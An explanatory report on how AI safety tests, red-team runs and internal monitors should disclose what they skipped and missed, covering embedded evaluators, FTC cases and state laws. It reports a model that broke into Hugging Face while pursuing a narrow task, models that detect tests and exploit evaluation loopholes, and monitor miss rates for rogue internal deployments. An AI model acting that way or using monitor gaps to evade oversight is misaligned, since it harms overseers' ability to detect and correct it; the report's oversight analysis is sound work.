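Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. By the reasoning used for planted flaws, finding all four known incidents supports a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. That bound may be too high, because all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner and may have been unusually alike. The result is good evidence that no large group of similar incidents remains, but weaker evidence that the search didn't miss a single unusual one. Anthropic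 published the numbers and the method, so readers can work out these limits themselves.

According to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and also to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

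One could reconcile the two accounts by arguing that a model may do harm while pursuing an assigned goal without having a misaligned goal of its own. But a legislator who read only the letter would still have concluded that the problem was a badly configured network. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin that the letter was among several things that could have been handled better.

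Legislators also encounter company claims in public debate, where qualifiers tend to be dropped. OpenAI's figure of 99.9%, for example, applied to internal coding traffic, and without that qualifier it becomes a claim about the whole company. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, warns in a policy brief that companies test systems on narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims about abilities such as "reasoning", and that this is driving misguided policy. It advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief is mostly about exaggerated ability, and its main example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions, but policymakers can ask the same three questions about safety claims.

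People also leave the qualifications out of alarming results. Some tests check for scheming, which is when a model secretly works against its overseers. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that people have interpreted many of these tests in headline-grabbing ways that don't fully reflect the tests' limits. It quotes David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, who dismissed such evaluations as based on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". An official who has seen one exaggerated warning may ignore the next, even if it is carefully worded. Developers and critics who leave out the limits of frightening results therefore make it harder for others to persuade officials with similar tests.

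The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a shared summary of the research and discusses these limits directly. According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the 2026 edition notes that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control but are improving in relevant areas. It also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. The second point affects how far the first can be trusted, because much of what anyone knows about a system's capabilities comes from evaluations. A minister could mislead the public by quoting only the statement that current systems lack these capabilities, even if the quotation were accurate. The 2026 edition itself concludes that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before a model's release.

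Reporting rules could keep such qualifications attached to claims. In April 2025, *Audit Cards* found that most existing regulations and frameworks lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. Three months later, the European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers the most advanced models, requires evaluation results to be valid within the test, carry over to conditions outside it, and be reproducible. Developers must also minimise the risk that a test fails to bring out a model's abilities or that the model deceives its testers.

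The code deals with uncertainty mainly through safety margins. When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for the limits of its evidence. The code's example of such a limit is a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities. In a report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must justify its decision, describe the margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That last requirement would help with the invented safety case above, which would have to state that its conclusion fails if both safeguards depend on the same incomplete log.

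However, the code lets developers estimate risk in words such as "moderate" instead of numbers, so an estimate can leave out an interval like METR's 1.3 to 3. The full report goes to the AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. The developer must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials see some of the raw record. In the example at the start of this section, where 20 of 520 prompts timed out, five random samples would include a timeout only about 18% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but an official who has read "no harmful output in 520 prompts" and seen five polite refusals has little reason to do so.

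## What should a coverage disclosure contain?

The legislator who read "found it safe" couldn't work out the harm rate, partly because the tool's summary had no place for the 20 timeouts. A coverage disclosure would include such numbers. It states what a tool examined, what it skipped, what it cannot detect and how often it misses. Researchers and public bodies have proposed several reporting formats, but most cover only part of that list.

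### What the tool skipped

A scanner can follow Evron's rule of keeping "not analysed" separate from "clean" for some skipped files and break it for others. The version of OpenAnt he studied recorded the number of skipped test files in its results but did not count the files it dropped because of their names. A user might well have assumed that the reported number included every skipped file.

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, looked for similar information in 50 popular code repositories for testing and training AI agents. None of them showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the headline score. The audit has 51 entries because one repository handled failures in two ways. In 31 entries, the software dropped failures without a visible count, and in 11 it included serious failures in the score. In the other nine, it logged the failures elsewhere, so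 the developers would only have to move the count next to the score.

Masters and colleagues propose that every published score come with a "drops manifest", which lists the records and fields that went into the score, the filters the developer applied, and the details the scoring ignored. If privacy, licensing or size prevents a developer from publishing the full record, the manifest gives the reason and specifies whether the published part is, for example, redacted or only a summary. Reasons are useful in any list of skipped items, because "the user excluded this folder" and "the file was too large" call for different responses.

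A disclosure should also state the scoring rule. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the same model scored 63.7% with one group's evaluation code and 48.8% with another's. Masters and colleagues rescored saved outputs from several benchmarks and found that changing the rule alone could move a score by 20.9 percentage points. In the saved records of GAP, a project on the safe use of tools, they found that the agent had made forbidden tool calls in 20.6% of the responses certified as safe. A count of skipped runs would not have revealed those calls, which is a reason to keep the full record as well as the summary.

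Publishing a list of what a tool skips may help attackers decide where to hide a flaw. This objection is weak for the scanners Evron studied, because their code is public and attackers can already read the rules. Users seldom read the code, so they would learn from the list. The objection is stronger for a company's private monitor or for tests about biological weapons.

A developer can disclose different amounts of detail to different readers. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which draws on expert discussions at the industry body, outlines a three-tiered approach to balancing openness against the danger of spreading harmful information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from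 that body. A company could likewise publish the share of activity that its monitor skipped and tell only an auditor which activity it was. The public would have to trust the auditor about the details but would still know how much activity the monitor skipped.

### What has to accompany a clean result

Kaur's template for reporting a red-team test that finds nothing is the most demanding proposal. It has 22 fields, and she wants developers to complete it for each category of harm and each model before they use the result in a safety case.

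| What the reader needs to know | Fields in the template |
|---|---|
| What the test looked for, and how | Harm category and threat model; procedure |
| How much it tested | Trial unit; number of trials; harmful results; replies per prompt; correlation; effective sample size |
| Which harm rates the result rules out | Exact upper bound; bound adjusted for clustering |
| Whether the test could have found a problem | Smallest effect it was meant to detect; power; success rates against unsafe and acceptable models; discrimination between the two |
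| How far the result should move belief | Evidence required; likelihood ratio; strongest claim supported |
| Whether the result applies elsewhere | Distance from real use; consistency across rewordings; success of unfamiliar attacks; whether the harm may be too rare for this kind of test |

The fourth row has the largest gap between what developers could publish and what they do publish. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous ability, but almost none report how often their procedure brings it out.

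Kaur also writes that the template requires only data that a laboratory already holds when it runs the test. That is true of the counts but too optimistic about several other fields. She says the success rate against acceptable models is hard to estimate, and suggests using an upper bound on it. Nobody can measure the distance from real attacks without a large collection of them. The template also has developers estimate the correlation from the run or give an upper bound, but a run with no harmful replies contains no information about whether harmful replies cluster, so the estimate has to come from somewhere else.

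One formula in Kaur's disclosure form needs correcting. The form uses m for the number of replies per prompt, including in the formula for effective sample size. Elsewhere in her paper, m in that formula is the size of a cluster, such as the number of prompts built from one prompt template. A developer who took one reply per prompt and followed the form literally would enter m = 1, which would remove the correction for clustering however similar the prompts were.

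A developer that tests ten categories of harm would have to fill in 220 fields for every model, often under pressure to release it. But the harness already has most of the counts and could fill them in automatically. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a common standard can save time, since a hurried team no longer has to decide what to include. Their standard comes with a three-page form. If a team can't complete Kaur's whole template, it should fill in the numbers of trials, harmful results and skipped cases first, because nobody can reconstruct them later without the records.

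Disclosures can also become boilerplate. "Testing may not identify every risk" is true of every test, so it gives the reader no information about a particular one. A measured figure, such as "The scorer missed 20 of 400 harmful replies", is harder to copy from last year's report because it should change when the tool or the model changes. An auditor can also check whether it is correct. These are reasons to prefer required fields to a looser format. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which combines a reporting format with data about individual runs and benchmarks, is deliberately permissive rather than a checklist. That should make it easier to adopt, but it also lets a developer leave empty the fields that would reveal weaknesses.

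### Assumptions and safeguards

A coverage disclosure should include assumptions as well as counts. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a safety case should state and justify the assumptions behind its tests, including that the testers considered the important threats, that the test tasks resemble real ones, and that the testers brought out the model's abilities.

Developers who use a test to argue that their next model will also be safe must further assume that some measurable, milder ability will appear before the dangerous one and that testers will notice it in time. Barnett and Thiergart consider both assumptions poorly supported. The two abilities might emerge together, for instance because the same improvement in training caused both, or the time between them might be shorter than the time between tests. A developer who has to write these assumptions down will find it harder to present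 a test of today's model as evidence about next year's.

No list of gaps can include the ones nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model that was also trained on genetic data and might recognise a biological threat that people would miss. A disclosure can deal with this by listing what the developer examined and treating everything else as untested. That list stays accurate when someone discovers a new harm, unlike a claim to have tested for all relevant harms.

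Readers also need to know whether the safeguards were on during a test. A model may give no dangerous help because it doesn't know enough or because its safeguards stop it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report results before and after adding safeguards. The researchers illustrated the idea on four models that were already old by the end of 2026. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too mild to trigger a refusal. Then they turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon.

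| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 had much more knowledge than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so an attacker who got past its safeguards or stole the model would gain more. The last column alone hides this difference and makes the bottom three models look equally safe. Bowen and colleagues don't present this as a formal safety evaluation, and they sorted the models using arbitrary thresholds.

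The STREAM standard covers many of these items in its 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The criteria include the threat model, the scoring method, the model version, the active safeguards and the uncertainty. A developer must also say what evidence would show that its conclusion is wrong, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether those staff disagreed about the results. The standard covers the quality of the reporting and not of the test, as McCaslin and colleagues stress, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully.

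*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. None of the reports met the remaining seven, which included giving an example question and stating what would falsify the conclusion. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the results are a baseline, not a measure of how well companies follow it.

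*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* includes a case that shows how a test's answer format can hide an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. On a harder version, which required the model to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and it couldn't have compared the result with the harder version, which the test's developers recommended only later. But it could have warned that the easier format might be near its limit.

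*Audit Cards* adds information about the audit itself. According to McCaslin and colleagues, it covers constraints such as the available computing power and access to data, and independent checks such as peer review. Apollo Research has similarly secured permission to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work during its four-month pilot inside OpenAI, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". This lets readers tell whether auditors looked for a problem and found nothing or were not allowed to look.

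Official guidance doesn't yet fill the remaining gaps for red-team tests. NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, was open for comment until March 31, 2026. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on the draft, quotes the draft as saying that it focuses on capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to other properties of a model. The comment urges NIST to widen that scope and to make reliability a main objective of testing alongside accuracy. In AI 800-3, a document on statistical uncertainty, NIST uses data from 22 models to show that better statistical methods can often measure the uncertainty of a benchmark score more precisely.

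In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with ordinary tools. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide for evaluators, covers neither red-team testing nor the interpretation of results. STREAM also excludes red-team tests. A developer who wants to report a clean red-team run therefore has little to follow except Kaur's template.

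### What medical tests have to declare

Kaur compares AI testing with the early days of drug approval, when people took the absence of side effects in a small trial as evidence of safety. After disasters such as thalidomide, regulators still relied on trials, but they began to require that trials be large enough to detect harm and follow a plan registered in advance.

Diagnostic tests are an even closer comparison, since they too can miss what they are looking for. Researchers who study their accuracy use STARD, a checklist whose 2015 edition has 30 items. They have to state what the test is for, how many people dropped out at each stage, and how they treated missing or unclear results. They also compare the test's results with the patients' true condition in a table, and give confidence intervals. In the United States, the leaflet in a laboratory test kit has to state the test's intended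 use, the limits of the procedure, its measured performance, and any substances known to interfere with it, which are much like known blind spots in an AI tool.

Stating a benchmark's intended use would prevent a common misreading. XSTest, one of the eight test suites that Kaur examined, includes 250 safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses them. A good score shows that the model isn't overcautious. Yet people cite both suites like this and tests that try to provoke harm as evidence of whether a model is fit for release.

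The comparison with diagnostic tests fails because AI developers rarely have an independent way to find out what a tool missed. Medical researchers can count the cancers a test missed because a biopsy or a later illness can reveal them, whereas AI developers mostly have to rely on cases they planted themselves. Unlike a tumour, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. And while a diagnostic test that worked on last year's patients will probably work on this year's, a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor never did. An AI disclosure therefore needs an expiry date, which Kaur's template lacks.

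### A disclosure for 520 prompts

The disclosure below is for the red-team run whose 20 timeouts were missing from the tool's summary. Its entries are invented, except those marked "calculated", which follow from the invented ones.

| Entry | Disclosure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | To check whether the harm rate on requests like these is below 1% | Invented |
| Scope | English requests for dangerous instructions, one message each, sent to model version 3.1 with its normal safeguards | Invented |
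| Exclusions | 20 of 520 prompts timed out and were not analysed. All came from the template with the longest prompts. | Invented |
| Trial unit | One prompt with one reply; 500 trials, from 25 templates with 20 prompts each | Invented |
| Events | 0 of 500 replies flagged as harmful | Invented |
| Upper bound | 0.6%, with 95% confidence, if the prompts are independent | Calculated |
| Clustering | Correlation of 0.1 within a template, estimated from the control run | Invented |
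| Adjusted upper bound | 1.1%, with 95% confidence | Calculated |
| Positive control | A copy of the model without safety training gave 400 harmful replies to the same 500 prompts, according to human readers. The scorer flagged 380 of them. | Invented |
| Known blind spots | Other languages, longer conversations, repeated attempts at one prompt, and the template that timed out | Invented |
| Expiry date | March 5, 2027, or earlier if the model, its safeguards or the scorer changes | Invented |
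| Claim licensed | The model gives harmful replies to less than about 1.2% of prompts like those analysed | Calculated |

A reader who saw only "no harmful output in 520 prompts" would calculate an upper bound of 0.57% and conclude that the model had met the 1% target. The disclosure shows that the run fell just short of establishing this, because clustering raises the bound to 1.1%, and it rises to nearly 1.2% after allowing for the 5% of harmful replies that the scorer misses. The developer would need more templates, since adding prompts to the existing 25 would help much less.

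The result also supports a weaker claim on Kaur's scale. Suppose an unsafe model does harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%. If the 500 prompts were independent, a clean result would divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 12. With a correlation of 0.1, it would divide the odds by only about four. An unsafe model would pass 6.5% of the time instead of 0.7%, so the developer could no longer claim that its chance of passing was below 5%.

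The correlation is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from a copy of the model that failed on most prompts, and the real model might fail in a different pattern, such as on every version of one template and never on the others. If the correlation were 0.5, the adjusted bound would be 3.3%, so a careful developer would publish the bound for several correlations. None of these bounds cover the 20 unanalysed prompts, and the longest prompts may not behave like the rest.

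The positive control shows that the prompts reached the model and could produce harm, measures the scorer, and provides the no-safeguards result that Bowen and colleagues ask for. But it is an easy test of the scorer if a model without safety training misbehaves more blatantly than one that slips only occasionally. It also takes the most time, because someone has to read 500 replies, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes each. The other entries come from the harness's records or from decisions that the developer had to make before starting.

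### Claims about a monitor

A monitor has no fixed set of prompts, so its disclosure has to describe activity that keeps changing. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims about detection that a developer should be able to support. They wrote the post for Apollo Research, whose general approach is to have outside evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims (*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

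The first claim is that monitors cover every setting where the company uses its models internally. A single unmonitored research service would make this false, so the company needs a complete inventory of where its models run to support the claim. A company with gaps would have to make a weaker, numerical claim, such as "monitors reviewed 89% of our coding agents' activity in June".

The second claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs inside the company without authorisation. A developer needs to test the monitors on planted cases to support this claim. For offline monitoring, which reviews an agent's actions after they happen, GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends reporting the share of model outputs monitored in each type of use, the share of planted cases that the system sends to a human reviewer, and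 the share of those that the reviewer escalates.

Multiplying these shares gives the share of harmful runs that lead to action. If a monitor covers 95% of the activity, sends 80% of planted cases to a reviewer, and the reviewer escalates 90% of those, about 68% of harmful runs would lead to action. This assumes that harmful runs are spread evenly over the activity and that the planted cases resemble real ones, which GovAI also asks companies to ensure. GovAI would also have the disclosure include the time between an attack and its detection. The miss rate doesn't include this delay, but a monitor that reports a theft after three minutes is far more useful than one that reports it after three weeks.

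The third claim is that the monitors are trusted. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share the faults of the agents it watches, and good results on one kind of agent might not carry over to another. A developer could support the claim by naming the model behind each monitor and publishing the monitor's detection rates separately for agents built on that model and agents built on others. Without these details, two companies could both call their monitors "trusted" and mean entirely different things.

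### Does anyone use these formats, and do they help?

There are some signs of adoption among outside evaluators. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, says it follows the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard in every assessment, along with its own additional principles. Developers' disclosures about monitoring are less common. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their offline monitoring.

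Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the decline was in disclosure about training data and computing power, so it doesn't directly measure how well companies report their tests. The audit by Masters and colleagues is more relevant. It found that none of the 50 repositories showed failed runs beside the score.

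Disclosure has not been shown to improve readers' judgement. The experts McCaslin and colleagues consulted said what they would like to see in a report, and Masters and colleagues showed that researchers can learn more from fuller records, but neither finding shows whether a busy official would reach a better decision. *EvalCards* (2025) calls for studies that compare short and detailed reports, to see whether readers can find the conditions of a test, recognise unsupported claims and work out how to challenge them. It also calls for researchers to measure the effort of writing the reports. Such a study could use the 520-prompt example, giving one group of officials the one-line summary and another the full disclosure, then asking both whether the model had met its 1% target.

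## Who can hold toolmakers to their claims?

Somebody has to check that a coverage disclosure is true and make the company correct it if it isn't. The law, outside evaluators and customers can each do part of this. So far, the clearest corrections have come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Those corrections concerned a weapons scanner and a text detector, not tests of AI models.

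### Two detectors that missed too much

Evolv Technologies sells AI weapons scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the company had falsely advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

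The complaint also challenged the scanners' scope. According to a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the scanners detect only metal objects. If so, they would miss a weapon without metal, however well they detected other weapons.

The proposed settlement would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its detection accuracy, false-alarm rates or the results of any testing, and would let certain schools cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv did not admit wrongdoing, according to the BBC, whose earlier investigations had shown the claims to be false. The settlement has the force of law only once a federal judge signs it, and the FTC's case page lists the case as pending.

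Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is little better than a coin toss if half the texts are human. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or tuned the underlying model only for academic writing, so the 98% figure may have been fair for student essays. But the company claimed that accuracy "across all types of text" from AI programs, according to an analysis in the Federal Register (2025).

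The FTC issued its final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may now make claims about its detector's effectiveness only if they aren't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and file four yearly compliance reports. Neither of the FTC's announcements mentions a fine.

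The FTC can demand internal documents and doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive. But both cases depended on failures that outsiders could observe. A stabbing exposed the missed knife, and anyone with access to Workado's detector could test it. A monitor that runs only inside an AI company has no customers to complain about it, and outsiders can't test it on cases where the right answer is known.

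### State laws on safety statements

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

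The ban doesn't apply to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that it monitors 99% of its agents' activity, but an unknown logging fault has been losing a tenth of the records. If the company had checked its logs with ordinary care, the exception would probably protect it. If an engineer had reported the fault a month earlier, or nobody had ever checked the logs, the company might have made the statement in good faith but without reasonable grounds.

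A coverage disclosure would make SB 53's good-faith exception harder to abuse, because a company whose tool lists 20 timeouts can't easily claim it didn't know about them. The Workado order is stricter than SB 53 because it requires Workado to have evidence before making a claim, even one it sincerely believes. However, the order applies only to Workado.

SB 53 also has a narrow scope. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act wouldn't cover a false claim about ordinary bad medical advice, or a false claim by a separate company that makes only a red-team tool. The attorney general also doesn't routinely see a developer's logs. But the act protects certain employees in safety roles who report violations, and they may be the only people able to tell that a published coverage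 figure is wrong.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, forbade large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about their safety documents. Proving that a company knew its statement was misleading is harder than proving that the statement was unreasonable. But the ban on omissions would have suited safety reports well, because many of them mislead by leaving out a denominator or a count of skipped cases.

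Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The agreement cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million. It also set the act to take effect on January 1, 2027, and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

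The federal government has tried to block such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Evaluators inside the companies

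Outside evaluators can examine logs that regulators rarely see, but only on terms the company accepts. Those terms used to be strict. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that required assessors to get written approval before publishing their research and classed the agreement's terms as confidential. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

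In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* did the same in November for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings).

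The terms differ considerably:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with company equipment, a workspace and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
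| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including its monitoring records | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, their written reasoning, and selected alignment tests | Its own report, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

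METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the broadest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the working conditions, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company has no veto. OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires employee-level access, but accepted less in November.

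Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told MPR News that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can search all the logs it receives and still not know about a service that produced none, but an engineer who works on that service would know. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

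Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was down for a week, Apollo would need to find the gap in the records or get OpenAI's confirmation before publishing that. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could publish the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer had said.

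The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may matter more, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was internal. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report, so it would see a similar finding, but the public wouldn't. Transluce can at least publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and that is an improvement on a contract whose terms are secret.

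### What readers could check in METR's assessment

METR's November study of Anthropic's research gives the best idea so far of what readers get from deep access. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between August 12 and October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

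On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

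Readers can therefore see how much the estimate depends on METR's choices, and disagree with them. But they can't examine most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from accelerating other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, much like a coverage disclosure for the assessment.

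But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its accuracy in reporting the evidence. For example, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't easily form an independent view.

The access did reveal something that no outsider could have found and that the public version of Anthropic's August report left out: how close the estimated speed-up was to the twofold threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less confidence than the public one that the speed-up was below the threshold. It put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97.

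### Are such evaluators independent?

Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison. A bank supervisor works for the government, and the bank can't remove the supervisor. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, so METR's staff have a reason not to offend it.

Gyges' most serious objection is about personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that METR accepts free use of AI models, which is worth a great deal of money. He also traces $10 million of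 METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that the charity meant the money for METR, but says he can't prove it.

METR's published work partly answers this question. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and in November it found it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to publish either finding. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and used the free access mostly to analyse data. In August, METR announced funding commitments of around $71 million over six months, which will let it hire more people.

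Cotra (2026), a METR evaluator writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Readers would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but not that it made the right calls on hard scientific questions. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could see weak work.

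Publication addresses the worry about bias well, since personal ties matter less when anyone can check the reasoning, but it depends on the company's permission. Six weeks after Cotra's post, Anthropic's redactions kept METR's own assessment well short of her standard. Publication also doesn't answer the objection about authority. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged under a White House accord to work with outside evaluators, but a pledge doesn't let METR demand a document or stay in the building after the company asks it to leave.

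Evaluators have still changed what the public knows about coverage. METR's summer study at OpenAI gave readers a lower estimate than the company's own figure for coding, and the estimate applied to a wider range of agent traffic. METR had no power to make OpenAI publish either number.

### Buyers and independent testers

Unlike evaluators, customers can refuse to pay for a tool, but many don't ask for the evidence behind its maker's claims. According to Government Technology, Baltimore's public schools signed a four-year, $5.46 million contract with Evolv while the FTC was still investigating the company's claims.

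The schools could have run a simple test before signing, using the same reasoning NASA uses for cracks in metal. Someone would carry 29 knives of one kind through the scanner in varied bags and pockets. If the scanner detected all 29, the school could say with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of such knives. The school could also measure the false-alarm rate by scanning pupils at the same setting on an ordinary morning. The detection result would apply only to that kind of knife, but it would have given the schools a measured figure to write into the contract.

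NASA's 90% requirement shows that a customer can insist on a measured miss rate. Government rules for buying AI are looser. An April 2025 White House memo on AI procurement tells US agencies to secure the right to monitor and evaluate a product's performance during the contract, but it sets no maximum miss rate for safety tools, so an agency that wants one has to ask for it.

Insurers also have a financial reason to ask about a safeguard's miss rate, because they pay when the safeguard misses something. But an insurer doesn't need to know the miss rate if it excludes the risk, and in November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had sought permission from US regulators to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

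Antivirus software is the closest precedent for independent testing. Laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives run products on large collections of known malicious files and publish the share detected and the number of false alarms. Users can run a crude check with the EICAR file, a harmless text file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. The file is a positive control, so a program that doesn't detect it probably isn't running.

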